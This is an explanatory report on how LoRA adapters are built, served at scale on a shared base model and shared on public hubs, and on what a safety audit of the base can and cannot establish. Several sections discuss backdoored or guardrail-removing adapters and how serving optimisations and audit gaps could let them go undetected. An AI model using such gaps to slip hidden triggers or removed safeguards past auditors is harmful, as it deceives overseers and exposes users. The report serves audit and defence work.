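# LoRA adapters on a shared base model: how they are served and shared, and what an audit of the base covers

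## What an adapter is and what it means to audit the base

A LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adapter is a small file of numbers that changes how a large language model behaves without changing the model's own file. An operator can load one model onto a server and attach a medical adapter for one customer's request and a legal adapter for the next, which saves a great deal of memory. This complicates safety testing, because testing the shared model alone does not test any of the adapted models those customers use.

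### Weights, fine-tuning and the low-rank update

A language model reads text and computes a probability for each possible next fragment, using billions of numbers called weights, which are arranged in rectangular tables, or matrices. Most language models are transformers, which stack dozens of blocks of the same shape. In each block, an attention part uses four matrices (the query, key, value and output projections) to carry information between positions in the text, and a feed-forward part then processes each position separately. The developer sets the weights by training the model at length on general text, then usually trains it more briefly to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests.

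The base model is the full set of weights that many adapters share, usually as they stand after those later runs. Usage varies. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks and defences, uses "base" for models that have not had safety training and "instruct" for those that have.

Fine-tuning is further training on a narrower set of examples. Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight, so each new task produces another file as large as the original. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) addresses this problem, using the example of GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion weights that takes 350 GB per copy. It proposes freezing the weights and learning only a compact description of the change, on the hypothesis that the change a task requires has low rank.

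Rank counts independent directions. A change of rank 1 looks for a single pattern in the input and, in proportion to how strongly the pattern is present, adds a single fixed vector to the output. A change of rank r is a sum of r such changes. For one adapted layer, the computation becomes

h = W₀·x + (α/r)·B·A·x

Here x is the list of k numbers that enters the layer, and h is the list of d numbers that leaves it. W₀ is the base's d × k matrix, which training does not change. A has r rows and k columns and reduces the input to r numbers. B has d rows and r columns and expands those r numbers to d numbers. The rank r is far smaller than d or k. The adapter's maker chooses the constant α, which scales the result. The weight update, ΔW, is (α/r)·B·A, a matrix of the same shape as W₀. Training begins with random numbers in A and zeros in B, so ΔW starts at zero and the adapted model is initially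 identical to the base.

The scaling factor is easy to overlook. Hugging Face's *LoRA*, a guide to the company's adapter software, documents a variant that divides α by the square root of r instead of by r. With α and r both at 16, the factor is 1 under the original rule and 4 under the variant. The same two matrices then produce an update four times as large under the variant, which results in a different model.

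A low-rank update can still have a substantial effect. Hu and colleagues report that a rank of one or two was enough for the tasks they tried on GPT-3, where the full rank would have been 12,288, and that LoRA matched or beat full fine-tuning on four model families. They tested tasks such as classifying sentences and turning questions into database queries, so their results don't establish what low-rank updates can do in general, which is a question for theory.

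### How large an adapter is

Llama 3.1 8B is a convenient example. It has about eight billion weights, and Meta lets anyone download its files. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) lists 32 layers, a width of 4,096, 32 attention heads and 8 key/value heads. Each head is therefore 4,096 / 32 = 128 numbers wide. The query and output projections map 4,096 numbers to 4,096, while the key and value projections map 4,096 numbers to only 8 × 128 = 1,024.

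For a d × k matrix, A and B together hold r·(d + k) numbers. An adapter on all four attention projections thus needs, in each block,

2·r·(4,096 + 4,096) + 2·r·(4,096 + 1,024) = 26,624·r

At rank 16 over 32 blocks, this comes to 13.6 million numbers, about 0.17% of the base. Models commonly store each weight in 16 bits, or two bytes. Harvard Edge's *How Much Memory Does Llama-3 70B Actually Need?* (2026) uses this size to get 140 GB for a model of 70 billion weights.

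| | Numbers stored | One file | A thousand files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapter, rank 16, four attention projections | 13.6 million | 27 MB | 27 GB |
| Adapter, rank 16, attention and feed-forward matrices | 41.9 million | 84 MB | 84 GB |
| Full copy of the model | 8 billion | 16 GB | 16 TB |

The middle row matters because practice differs on which matrices to adapt, so an adapter's rank alone doesn't determine its size or which parts of the model it changes. *S-LoRA* (Sheng, Cao and colleagues, 2023), which presents a system for serving many adapters, describes adapting the four attention projections as typical. Hugging Face's software adapts only the query and value projections by default. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (2026) counts seven adapted matrices per block, four in attention and three in the feed-forward part. *Turbo Connection* (2026) calculates that adapting all seven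 takes 81,920·r parameters per block in Llama 3.1 8B, which gives the 41.9 million above.

### Merged adapters, separate adapters and edited checkpoints

An operator can apply an adapter in two ways. The first is to merge it into the base model by computing W₀ + ΔW once and storing the result in place of W₀. The merged model has the same shape and speed as the base, which "LoRA: Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models" presents as one of the method's main advantages. To change tasks, the operator subtracts one update and adds another. The second way is to keep A and B separate and add (α/r)·B·A·x to W₀·x for each request. The outputs are the same apart from rounding.

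Whether to merge adapters into the base or keep them separate matters once there are many of them. Sheng and colleagues point out that merging requires a full copy of the model for each adapter, and that swapping updates in and out of one copy prevents requests for different adapters from running together. With separate adapters, all requests can share the compute-heavy multiplication by W₀, which makes it practical to batch them.

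Whether the adapter stays separate or is merged into the base also matters to an auditor. While it stays separate, the base file on the server remains byte for byte the file that the auditor examined, even if the adapter changes the model's answers. A permanent merge changes the weights and leaves no adapter file to examine, only a checkpoint (a complete saved set of weights) of the usual 16 GB. Hugging Face offers one command that merges the adapter into the weights and discards it, and another that keeps the adapter so that the operator can reverse the merge.

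Size alone does not distinguish such a checkpoint from one in which every weight was retrained. Someone who has the original base can subtract each of its weight matrices from the matching one in the checkpoint. If a single LoRA adapter accounts for the change, each difference will have a rank of at most r, apart from rounding. Full fine-tuning and direct editing of weights do not impose this limit.

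An adapter package can contain more than the formula shows. Hugging Face's *Parameter-efficient fine-tuning* describes the standard package as a file of weights plus a short configuration file, in which one field gives the name or location of the base. Unlike a checksum (a short code computed from a file's exact contents), a name does not prove which weights somebody loaded. The package may also include entire layers that the maker retrained without any limit on rank. The configuration can rearrange the base too, as in Hugging Face's example of a setting that turns a five-layer model into a seven-layer one by using two layers twice. One initialisation method in the same guide alters the base weights before training, so the maker does not start from the published weights. An auditor who has read only the rank in the configuration file may have missed most of the change.

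### What an audit can claim

Users get answers from the deployed configuration, which combines the base, one or more adapters, and the scaling. A base audit is any examination of the base without an adapter, whether by testing it or by inspecting its internals. An adapter audit examines one adapter, either from its weights alone or from how the base behaves with the adapter applied.

"Audit" is used loosely. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) uses it to mean a structured evaluation that aims to identify risks and improve transparency by assessing how well models and methods meet stated criteria. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for third-party scrutiny of the leading AI companies, distinguishes two parts of an audit, verification, which checks whether a specific claim is true, and evaluation, which measures or characterises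 a system. This distinction is useful here because an audit of weights can support three different kinds of claim, and an adapter affects each of them differently.

The simplest claim about a base model is file identity, meaning that its weights are those of a particular published model. A checksum can confirm this. When an adapter is kept separate, the claim remains true of the base but gives no information about the adapter.

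A claim of measured behaviour reports what a system did on a set of inputs, for example that it refused 98 of 100 harmful requests. Measuring this requires only black-box access, meaning the ability to send inputs and read outputs. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that auditors should have at least this much access because it provides concrete evidence about the specific system under audit. That system may be the bare base, but if the auditor sent the requests to a commercial service, the result describes whatever combination of base, adapter and input or output filters the service was running that day. Casper and colleagues note that black-box access does not let an auditor study these components separately. They add that there are far too many possible inputs to test them all, and that black-box methods have proved unreliable at finding failures that ordinary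 test sets do not provoke, such as backdoors.

Claims about internal structure describe how the model produces its behaviour, for example that a certain set of weights drives refusals or that the model holds some piece of dangerous knowledge. Checking them requires white-box access to the weights and to the intermediate numbers the model computes. An adapter can invalidate these claims as well as test scores, even though W₀ is still in the formula, because each layer's input depends on the layers before it. An adapter in the first block changes the x that enters the second, so even a layer with no adapter of its own receives inputs that it never received during the audit. Claims about what W₀ does in the running model therefore need a fresh check, although statements about the numbers in W₀ remain true.

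White-box access also lets auditors fine-tune the model, which Casper and colleagues recommend as a way to find dormant harmful capabilities and risks from changes after deployment. This is still an audit of the base, but it also examines some of the models that fine-tuning can produce from it.

*Audit Before You Merge* (Aharon, Glazer and Aharon, 2026) proposes two quick checks for an adapter. The base that the adapter declares must exactly match the base in use, and the update must not be negligible. The paper measures the update's size as the square root of the sum of the squared entries of ΔW across all layers, and requires the result to exceed 1.0. One public "code" adapter for Llama 3.1 scored 0.02, which made it indistinguishable from no adapter. Another was listed for Llama 3.1 but had been trained on the older Llama 3. Its update measured about 46, larger than that of any of the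 four adapters that passed (1.07 to 16.62), so a size check alone would have accepted it. The paper says that any threshold between 0.1 and 1.5 would give the same decisions, but a threshold of 1.5 would reject the adapter that scored 1.07. The two checks test whether an adapter is what it purports to be and whether it does anything. The paper states that an adapter can pass both and still contain a backdoor or a jailbreak.

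### The question in two forms

Suppose an auditor has established a finding about the base, such as that it refuses requests for help with weapons. The single-adapter question is whether the finding also holds for W₀ + ΔW, where ΔW comes from one given adapter. The class question is whether it holds for every ΔW in some class, such as all adapters of rank 16 or less, all adapters whose makers trained them on harmless data, or all adapters on a certain hub.

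Claims about a single adapter and claims about a whole class of adapters call for different evidence. For a single adapter, the auditor can load the configuration and repeat the tests, and the difficulty is mostly the amount of testing. A thousand adapters require a thousand rounds, and if users may apply two at once, there are also 499,500 pairs to test, even with the scaling fixed. If the class is unlimited, testing cannot prove that a claim holds for every adapter in it, though one counterexample can disprove the claim.

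The difficulty of the class question depends on how wide the class is. Real adapters fall between two extremes. An adapter with a size of 0.02 hardly changes the model, so nearly every finding about the base carries over. At the other extreme, Hu and colleagues observe that LoRA can express roughly what ordinary fine-tuning can if it is applied to every weight matrix, its rank is raised to that of the matrices, and a few minor parameters are trained as well. That class contains more or less any model of the same shape, including models that comply with every request, so no finding about the base's conduct could hold for the whole class.

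The findings that matter most here concern two kinds of failure, which Li and colleagues also distinguish in their survey. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger; on other inputs the model seems normal. Safety can also drift across a broad range of inputs without a trigger. In the severe case, called guardrail removal, the model complies with harmful requests that the base refuses. Repeating the base's safety tests on the adapted model has a fair chance of exposing guardrail removal, but will probably miss a backdoor unless the tests happen to include the trigger. Li and colleagues treat the distribution of adapters as a separate attack route, in which the attacker publishes an adapter for others to download and merge and needs no access to the victim's training process.

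Proposals for auditing AI companies do not yet fit this arrangement well. *Frontier AI Auditing* says that an audit of a company that builds on someone else's model is fully credible only if the underlying model has also been audited. It does not treat a base audit as sufficient, since it also calls for deployment-level assessments and warns that a one-time check can soon go out of date. But it covers only developers, and a company that hosts a fine-tuning service does not count as the developer of what its customers make there. An adapter that a customer trains on such a service can therefore easily fall outside every audit.

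Several kinds of evidence bear on the two questions. Benchmarks of serving systems show which configurations operators can run, and observation of hubs and commercial services shows which ones people share and use. Theoretical results can cover a whole class of adapters at once, but they rest on assumptions that real models may not meet. Fine-tuning tests start from a safe model and measure how much further training its safeguards withstand. Attack experiments build a harmful adapter on purpose, and a single success refutes a claim that every adapter of that type is harmless. Composition experiments test for behaviour that appears only when adapters are used together. Detector evaluations measure how well an inspector can tell harmful adapters from harmless ones before any harm occurs. Documentation affects whether anyone can later determine which adapter produced a given answer.

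## How one server runs thousands of adapters

A server that keeps adapters separate from the base can work on requests for many adapters at the same time. Each request contains a prompt and an adapter's identifier, and the server combines the base and the adapter only while it computes the answer. Two research systems, Punica and S-LoRA, showed in 2023 how to do this at a useful speed. Later systems are faster, but some are faster because they change the model that produces the answer.

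### One shared multiplication and many small ones

A language model generates text one token at a time (a token is a fragment of text, on average about three quarters of an English word). In the prefill stage, the model processes the whole prompt at once and produces the first token. In the decode stage, it produces one more token per step. The server keeps some of the attention layers' results for each token so that the model doesn't have to process the earlier text again at every step. These stored results, called the key-value (KV) cache, grow as the response gets longer.

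Decoding one request at a time makes poor use of a graphics processor (GPU), because the GPU must read billions of weights from memory to produce each token. Adding more requests to a step adds little time, because they can all use the weights that the GPU has just read. *Punica* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2023) reports that, with short texts, a step took 11 milliseconds for one request and 13 milliseconds for 32, which is about 27 times as many tokens per second. With longer texts, the time rose from 17 to 34 milliseconds, which still gives 16 times as many.

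Earlier serving systems could batch requests this way only if they were all for exactly the same model. Keeping the adapters separate from the base weights W₀ removes this limit, because every request then needs the same multiplication by W₀.

Suppose that four requests reach a server running Llama 3.1 8B: two for a medical adapter, one for a legal adapter and one for a customer-service adapter, all of rank 16. During decoding, each request arrives at the first query projection as a vector of 4,096 numbers. The server then does the following:

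1. It multiplies all four vectors by W₀ in a single operation, ignoring the adapters.
2. It multiplies each vector by the A matrix of its own adapter, which reduces the vector to 16 numbers.
3. It multiplies each set of 16 numbers by the matching B matrix, which gives 4,096 numbers again, and applies the scaling factor.
4. It adds each result to the corresponding output of step 1.

The server repeats this at every adapted matrix in all 32 blocks, and then each request has its next token. For each vector, W₀ requires 4,096 × 4,096, or 16.8 million, multiplications. The adapter requires 16 × (4,096 + 4,096), or 131,072, which is 1/128 as many.

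Each adapter changes the inputs to later layers, so the same prompt produces different KV caches under a medical adapter and a legal one, and the server must keep those caches separate.

### Batching the small multiplications

The adapter multiplications involve less work but are harder to run efficiently. A GPU does best with a few large operations, and a server that loops through the adapters one by one gives it many tiny ones. Chen and colleagues wrote a kernel (a program that runs on the GPU) called Segmented Gather Matrix-Vector Multiplication, or SGMV, that processes all the adapters in a batch together. The server groups the batch's requests by adapter and gives the kernel a list of where each group ends. Different parts of the GPU then process the groups in parallel, using the adapter matrix for each group. The kernel runs twice for each adapted matrix, once with A to shrink the vectors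 and once with B to expand them.

When the batch grew from 1 request to 64, the time for this operation rose from 37 to 116 microseconds if every request used a different adapter, and from 37 to 40 if they all used the same one. This difference barely affects the time for a whole layer, because attention and the multiplication by W₀ take much longer. Punica's scheduler can therefore ignore which adapter a request uses. It sends each new request to the busiest GPU that still has room, so that lightly loaded GPUs empty out and the operator can release them.

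In a test on one GPU, Punica answered 1,000 requests using Llama 2 7B, with text lengths taken from real chatbot conversations. It produced 1,044 tokens per second regardless of how the requests were spread over adapters. The comparison was with vLLM, a widely used open-source serving program that could not yet apply adapters. Running the base model alone, vLLM reached 1,140 tokens per second when all the requests were for one model, but its batches shrank to between one and three requests when the requests were for many models. The paper's headline figure, 12 times higher throughput, is a comparison with systems that had this limitation. Current versions of vLLM use kernels derived from Punica, so the figure is now mainly of historical interest.

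All the adapters in Punica's tests had random weights, since the values of the weights do not affect speed. The tests therefore did not measure the quality or safety of the answers.

### Memory for adapters and caches

GPU memory is too small to hold thousands of adapters alongside the base model and the caches. S-LoRA, Sheng and colleagues' system, keeps every adapter in main memory (the memory attached to the server's CPU) and copies to the GPU only those the current batch needs. Chen and colleagues put the copy time at about 2 milliseconds, compared with about 30 for a decode step, so the copy can finish while the GPU works on other requests. S-LoRA also fetches adapters for queued requests in advance. Main memory therefore limits how many adapters one server can offer. The largest machine in the S-LoRA tests had 670 GB, enough for more than 20,000 adapters of 27 MB each.

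This copying can waste GPU memory. KV caches grow as requests run and disappear when they finish, and adapters of different ranks differ in size. If the server gave each item one continuous stretch of memory, the memory would soon have many gaps too small to use. S-LoRA instead divides the spare GPU memory into equal pages, each holding one vector as long as the model's width. In a given layer, a cache matrix for 100 tokens takes 100 pages and an adapter matrix of rank 16 takes 16. Caches and adapters use the same pool, so a page that held part of an adapter can later hold part of a cache. S-LoRA uses its own kernels to read matrices from scattered pages and to handle several ranks in one batch.

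Sheng and colleagues compared S-LoRA with two simpler setups on a single GPU with 80 GB of memory, using Llama 7B and adapters of rank 8. One merged each adapter into its own full copy of the model and ran the copies under vLLM. The other used Hugging Face's adapter library and swapped adapters between batches. The table shows how many requests per second each handled.

| Adapters | S-LoRA | Merged copies in vLLM | Hugging Face library |
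|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8.05 | 2.04 | 0.88 |
| 100 | 7.99 | out of memory | 0.25 |
| 1,000 | 7.64 | out of memory | not run |
| 2,000 | 7.61 | out of memory | not run |

S-LoRA's throughput falls by only about 5% when the number of adapters goes from 5 to 2,000. A batch has room for a limited number of requests, so beyond a certain point the number of adapters active at once stays the same however many are stored in main memory. This test used synthetic traffic. A more realistic test used logs from Chatbot Arena, a website that offers many models, and treated each model as an adapter. It showed a similar pattern, but with only about 26 adapters.

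Sheng and colleagues found that merging a single adapter into the base was faster than computing it separately, because the server merges only once. With more than two adapters, the time lost in switching outweighed the saving. *Serving Heterogeneous LoRA Adapters in Distributed LLM Inference Systems* (Jaiswal, Arun and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called dLoRA that uses both methods. It merges adapters into the base dynamically and moves requests and adapters between copies of the model. Merging complicates even the simplest audit claim, file identity, because while an adapter is merged, the GPU runs W₀ + ΔW even though the base file on disk still matches its checksum.

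### Mixed ranks and uneven demand

Putting adapters of different ranks in one batch slows down the lower-rank ones. On Llama 7B, Jaiswal and colleagues found that the time to first token for the slowest 5% of rank-8 requests rose by 84% when those requests shared a server with rank-128 requests. They attribute this to the kernels in Punica and S-LoRA, which size their units of work to fit the highest rank in the batch, so a rank-8 request takes nearly as long as one with a much higher rank.

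LoRAServe reduces the mixing of ranks on each server by choosing which servers handle which adapters. At regular intervals, it estimates the traffic for each adapter, calculates how many servers each rank needs, and groups adapters of the same rank where it can. It puts the remaining adapters on servers that already handle high ranks. If a request reaches a server that does not have the adapter, the server fetches it from another machine over a fast network link.

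LoRAServe's developers tested it on eight hours of traffic from an unnamed company, mostly using four servers. It achieved up to twice the throughput of S-LoRA, or served the same traffic with up to 50% fewer GPUs. Compared with Toppings, a newer system that routes each request according to current load, it achieved up to 20% higher throughput or used up to 17% fewer GPUs. The trace contained 250,138 requests but only five adapters, so the developers relabelled the requests to simulate 50, 100 or 200. The test therefore used real arrival times and text lengths but an assumed distribution of traffic across adapters.

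The company had more than a thousand adapters in production in October 2025. For the base model and region that the paper examines, five adapters received over 70% of the requests. Each of the others received less than 1%, too little to justify a dedicated GPU. Jaiswal and colleagues suggest merging the most popular adapters into the base and running them on dedicated servers. A company that did this would run a few merged checkpoints and many separate adapters, and an auditor would need to examine both.

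### Why operators offer many variants of a few bases

If every variant is a separate model that needs k GPUs, n variants need k × n GPUs, as Chen and colleagues point out. Adapters on the same base can share k GPUs until the traffic becomes too heavy. They also take less storage than separate models. Jaiswal and colleagues estimate that a typical adapter for a 200 GB base takes 2 GB. Only requests for the same base can be batched into one decode step, so an operator does better with a few popular bases than with the same traffic spread over many.

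The savings apply to training too. Tinker, a service that Thinking Machines launched in October 2025, lets customers fine-tune models with public weights, such as Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen, on the company's machines. According to The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati introduces Tinker*, the service uses LoRA so that several training runs can share the same hardware, which the company expects to lower costs. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* gives serving many adapters from one base model as a practical reason to prefer LoRA to full fine-tuning.

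Cerebras, an AI chip maker, has a product in private preview called Multi-LoRA, which serves many adapters on one shared base model. The company manages the base model and the system that applies the adapters. Customers of a managed service like this send prompts and receive answers, and usually cannot see which optimisations the operator has switched on. This matters to an auditor because some optimisations can change the answers.

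### Compression that alters the adapters

Punica, S-LoRA and LoRAServe change where and when the server does its arithmetic, but they keep the LoRA formula. Brüel Gabrielsson, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Compress then Serve*, replace the adapters with smaller approximations. Their method looks for structure that many adapters have in common, and rewrites the product for each adapter i as

BᵢAᵢ ≈ U·Sᵢ·Vᵀ

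Here, a group of adapters shares the large matrices U and V, and each adapter i has its own small square matrix Sᵢ. An algorithm chooses these matrices to minimize the total squared difference between the original products and their approximations. For a matrix 4,096 numbers wide and a rank of 16, an ordinary adapter stores 131,072 numbers and Sᵢ stores 256. U and V can stay on the GPU, so the server has very little to fetch for each request. By the paper's formula, 1,024 adapters in 25 groups take up about as much space as 27 ordinary adapters.

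With more than a thousand compressed adapters, the system kept 80% of the throughput of a single merged adapter and was 1.6 times as fast as vLLM with uncompressed adapters. The speed test used randomly generated adapters and only ten tokens per response. Such short responses make a server change adapters often, which probably favours a method that avoids loading them.

The approximation is exact only if the shared rank is as high as the combined rank of the group. For 100 unrelated adapters of rank 16, the combined rank is about 1,600, but the paper uses shared ranks of 16 to 64, so compression loses some of each adapter's update. An adapter loses less when it is grouped with similar adapters, because they compress well together.

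To test whether compression harms performance, the researchers trained 1,000 adapters for Mistral 7B Instruct, each on a different task. They scored the answers with Rouge-L, which measures how closely the wording matches a reference answer. When the relative error in the updates was below 0.6, the compressed adapters kept at least 99% of the original score, and some scored higher than before.

An error of 0.6 is large, so two clearly different updates can earn nearly the same score. The paper also reports agreement, which is how often the original and compressed versions gave identical outputs. It treats agreement as less important than the task score because practitioners mainly care how well an adapter does its intended task. This is a sensible priority for a customer, but an auditor has more reason to care about agreement. If an adapter's training also taught the model to decline certain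 requests, a Rouge-L score on the main task would not show whether the refusals had survived compression. Nor would it show whether a backdoor had disappeared with the discarded part of the update or remained intact.

Brüel Gabrielsson and colleagues recommend running a new adapter uncompressed at first, then having a background job periodically recompress the whole collection and substitute the new versions. An adapter's effective update can therefore change after it passes an audit, even though its owner has changed nothing, and the new update depends partly on what other customers have uploaded. They checked whether one adapter picks up another's skills when the two are compressed together, and found no improvement on the other adapter's task. This study, which they call preliminary, doesn't address whether someone could upload an adapter designed to damage the others in its group.

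### Letting the base finish the response

*LoRazor* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a server that can stop using an adapter partway through a response. The server always applies the adapter to the prompt but may drop it after any decode step, and the base alone then generates the rest of the response. The server keeps the existing KV cache, so the base continues from intermediate results that the adapter helped to produce.

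LoRazor has two ways of deciding when to drop the adapter. In the simpler one, the operator tests each adapter on sample tasks and picks a fixed number of steps. The other uses a small predictor that reads the model's final internal vector after each step and estimates the risk of dropping the adapter at that point. To train the predictor, LoRazor completes a partly written response twice, once with the adapter and once without, and labels the point risky if only the answer with the adapter is correct. The label depends only on correctness, so if both answers are correct, the point is labeled "not risky" even if one of them also contains something harmful.

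The test used one adapter for each of four tasks on two bases, Llama 3.2 3B and Mistral 7B. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. For early release, the predictor used the same setting as in the main speed tests.

| Base and task | Base alone | Adapter throughout | Early release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, science questions | 38.00 | 90.00 | 87.27 |
| Llama, database queries | 44.00 | 65.34 | 62.54 |
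| Llama, medical questions | 45.48 | 52.55 | 52.42 |
| Llama, school mathematics | 6.14 | 44.02 | 41.24 |
| Mistral, science questions | 74.00 | 92.93 | 90.73 |
| Mistral, database queries | 57.06 | 68.44 | 65.76 |
| Mistral, medical questions | 47.45 | 59.47 | 59.99 |
| Mistral, school mathematics | 10.54 | 54.33 | 52.59 |

Early release keeps most of the adapter's benefit, with an average relative loss of 2.89%. But according to the paper, neither rule guarantees a correct result for any particular request, and a change in the workload may require a new calibration.

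One result suggests that mixing the base and adapter can cause failures that neither has alone. Mistral's database queries were less accurate when the adapter ran for two decode steps than when it stopped right after the prompt. The paper's explanation is that the adapter began queries in a form that the base could not complete correctly.

The same problem could affect safety. Ordinary tests run either the base alone or the adapter throughout, so they don't cover a base that takes over halfway through an answer, with a cache computed under the adapter. If the adapter removes the model's guardrails, the base might start refusing again, or it might complete the harmful answer the adapter began. If the adapter adds caution, such as a warning at the end of medical advice, the base might leave it out. LoRazor's accuracy tests can't show which of these happens.

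Most of LoRazor's speedup comes from GridTrim, a component that cuts unused GPU work without changing the adapter calculation. With 256 requests in a batch, raising the number of adapters from 8 to 128 increased vLLM's decode step on Llama from 22 to 49 milliseconds. Punica's finding that the mix of adapters hardly matters came from smaller batches. Part of the extra time is waste, because vLLM reserves enough GPU work for the full batch for every adapter, even one with only a few requests. GridTrim alone made vLLM 2.33 times as fast on Llama and 2.44 times as fast on Mistral. Adding early release raised these figures to 2.56 and 3.02, further gains of about 10% and 24%. An operator could therefore use GridTrim alone and get most of the speedup without changing the model that an auditor tested.

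### What speed tests leave unmeasured

Benchmarks of serving systems measure throughput, waiting times and, for methods that change the calculation, scores on ordinary tasks, but not how often the system refuses harmful requests. The adapters they use are often stand-ins. For the LoRazor speed tests, Li and colleagues used 32 copies of each of the four adapters they had trained, for a total of 128. This is adequate for timing but gives only four different adapted models per base.

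Serving systems that use the same formula can still give slightly different results. In the LoRazor tests, vLLM and S-LoRA both applied the adapter at every step, yet Mistral scored 54.33% on school mathematics with vLLM and 55.12% with S-LoRA, a net difference of about 10 questions out of 1,319. The paper does not explain the gap, but rounding is a plausible cause, since a tiny numerical difference can change one token and therefore everything that follows it. An auditor who repeats a test on another serving system should not expect every answer to match.

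Average accuracy is also a poor guide to rare behaviour. Suppose one request in a thousand is harmful, and an optimisation makes the model comply with all of them instead of refusing. If each failure counted as a wrong answer, overall accuracy would fall by 0.1 percentage points. In one experiment, Li and colleagues chose stopping rules that could lose up to 2 points on the sample tasks, so this drop would be well within the limit. Their test would not detect it anyway, because the sample tasks are science, medicine, mathematics and database questions and include no harmful requests.

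To support a claim about what users receive, an auditor would have to run the safety tests through the production server with its optimisations switched on. For LoRazor, the auditor would have to use the operator's actual stopping rule for each adapter. For *Compress then Serve*, the auditor would have to test the compressed version and repeat the tests whenever the background job replaces it.

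## What is observed on public hubs and in production services

Researchers have counted and sampled adapters on public hubs and analysed logs from commercial services to find out what people upload and use, which benchmarks of server capacity don't show. These records are good evidence of how many adapters there are and how popular they are, but much weaker evidence of how the adapted models behave, because the people who collected them mostly did not test how the models respond to harmful requests.

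### The size of the hubs

Hugging Face runs a hub where anyone can upload and download models. In 2025 the hub had more than 2 million public models and 13 million users, according to Hugging Face (2026). Its model listing showed 2,977,069 models by mid-June 2026. When NVIDIA agreed to buy the company for $12.9 billion in September 2026, the hub had more than 3 million models and 18 million users, according to *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (Huang, 2026).

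These totals count newly trained models, fine-tuned copies, quantized copies (which store each weight in fewer bits) and adapters together as "models". The closest available figure to an adapter count is in *The Appeal and Reality of Recycling LoRAs with Adaptive Merging* (Liu, Je and colleagues, 2026), which puts the number of LoRAs on Hugging Face at "hundreds of thousands" in February 2026. The paper cites the hub's filter for uploads that use Hugging Face's adapter library. That library also supports other methods, and the filter depends on how uploads are labelled, so the figure is only a rough guide to scale.

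Counts for model families have the same limitation. Constellation Research quotes a Hugging Face report from summer 2026 that lists 151,448 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models and 82,506 derivatives of Google's models. Between 180 and 210 new Qwen derivatives appeared each day in the first seven months of the year. The third-largest source of derivatives is Unsloth, an account that publishes quantized and fine-tuning-ready copies of other developers' models. Someone who trains an adapter on one of these copies may name the copy as the base instead of the original model, which makes it harder to tell which base audit applies.

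Civitai, a hub for image generation, trains adapters in large numbers. RunPod, a cloud company that supplies Civitai with GPUs, quotes one of Civitai's engineers as saying that the site trained 868,069 unique LoRAs on RunPod's machines in one month. The figure comes from promotional material and counts training runs, not public uploads, so users may never have shared many of these adapters. Testing each one for a minute on a single machine would take about 20 months.

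Many people who modify models did not train them. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) describes a growing group of organisations that quantize, fine-tune or repackage major base models, or build artistic adapters for them. It also finds that models with disclosed training data accounted for 79.3% of downloads in 2022 but 39% in 2025. These figures cover all open models, not just adapters. Even so, an auditor who wants to know what went into a downloaded model will often have only its weights and description.

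### The 958 adapters for one popular base

Liu and colleagues wanted a realistic pool of public adapters for experiments on merging. They chose Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the base with the most public LoRAs at the time, and also accepted adapters for quantized versions of it. They then excluded:

- uploads without licence information, and files that were not in the safetensors format, which stores only data (some older formats can run code when a user loads them);
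- methods other than LoRA and the variant that divides α by the square root of r, and adapters for tasks other than generating text;
- adapters that use different ranks or scaling factors in different layers, or that retrain selected entries in the vocabulary;
- adapters whose matrices did not fit the stated base, or whose weights contained abnormally large or invalid numbers.

This left 958 adapters for one base. The total of several hundred thousand covers every base on the hub, so the difference doesn't show how many adapters are unusable. Choosing a single base probably accounts for most of the reduction, since Liu and colleagues mention "over 1,000" fine-tuned variants of this Llama model.

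The filters suit a merging experiment, but they make the pool less useful as a sample for a security audit. They exclude adapters that have no stated licence, use an unsafe file format, or have unusual settings in a few layers. An attacker need not state a licence or choose a safe format, and an adapter with unusual settings deserves more scrutiny than an ordinary one. Aharon and colleagues also point out that checks for matrix shapes and invalid numbers can't detect an adapter made for a different version of the base. Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 have the same architecture, so an adapter for one will load on the other without an error.

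Liu and colleagues tested whether the adapters were useful on 62 tasks, ranging from science questions to language understanding. For each combination of adapter and task, they used 100 examples of the task to tune how strongly the adapter acted on each matrix. The best adapters beat the base by more than 5% in relative terms on several tasks, and most gained 1% to 5% on many tasks. Few did meaningfully better than a new adapter trained on the same 100 examples.

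These results show that many public adapters contain something useful, but they don't measure the adapters as published. The tuning could shrink an unhelpful adapter almost to nothing, so that the model scores about as well as the base. A user who applies the same adapter at its stated scaling gets a different deployed configuration, which may be worse. The 62 tasks also measure skill at useful work, so they can't show whether an adapter has weakened the base's refusals.

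### Whether an adapter fits the base

Public adapters often don't match the base that a user wants to attach them to. Aharon and colleagues propose checking that an adapter's base matches and that its update size is above 1.0. These checks flagged two of the six Llama adapters the researchers first considered. They had picked those six by hand, so they drew a separate sample to measure how common the problem is.

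The sample came from a Hugging Face search for phrases combining "lora" with the name of a base. After duplicates and previously studied adapters were removed, 40 adapters were chosen at random for each of two bases. An adapter counted as loadable if both its configuration and its weights could be opened.

| Base under test | Loadable | Different base | Near-zero update | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
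| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 35 of 40 | 15 | 10 | 6 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.3 | 27 of 40 | 26 | 1 | 0 |
| Both | 62 of 80 | 41 (66%) | 11 (18%) | 6 (7.5% of 80) |

The percentages for adapters with a different base and adapters with a near-zero update are shares of the loadable adapters. At least four loadable Llama adapters failed but were in neither group. Their updates may have been below the 1.0 threshold but too large to count as near zero.

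The check behind the 7.5% pass rate compared every adapter with the base under test, although Aharon and colleagues describe the rate in their introduction as the share of adapters that pass "for their declared base". Almost all of the Mistral adapters declared version 0.1 or 0.2 and failed because the test was for version 0.3. They may work well on the versions they were made for. Aharon and colleagues acknowledge in their caveats that the result measures how often an adapter would be wrong for a user who picked it from the search results and applied it to the chosen base. It therefore estimates a risk of misuse, not the share of public adapters that are defective or malicious.

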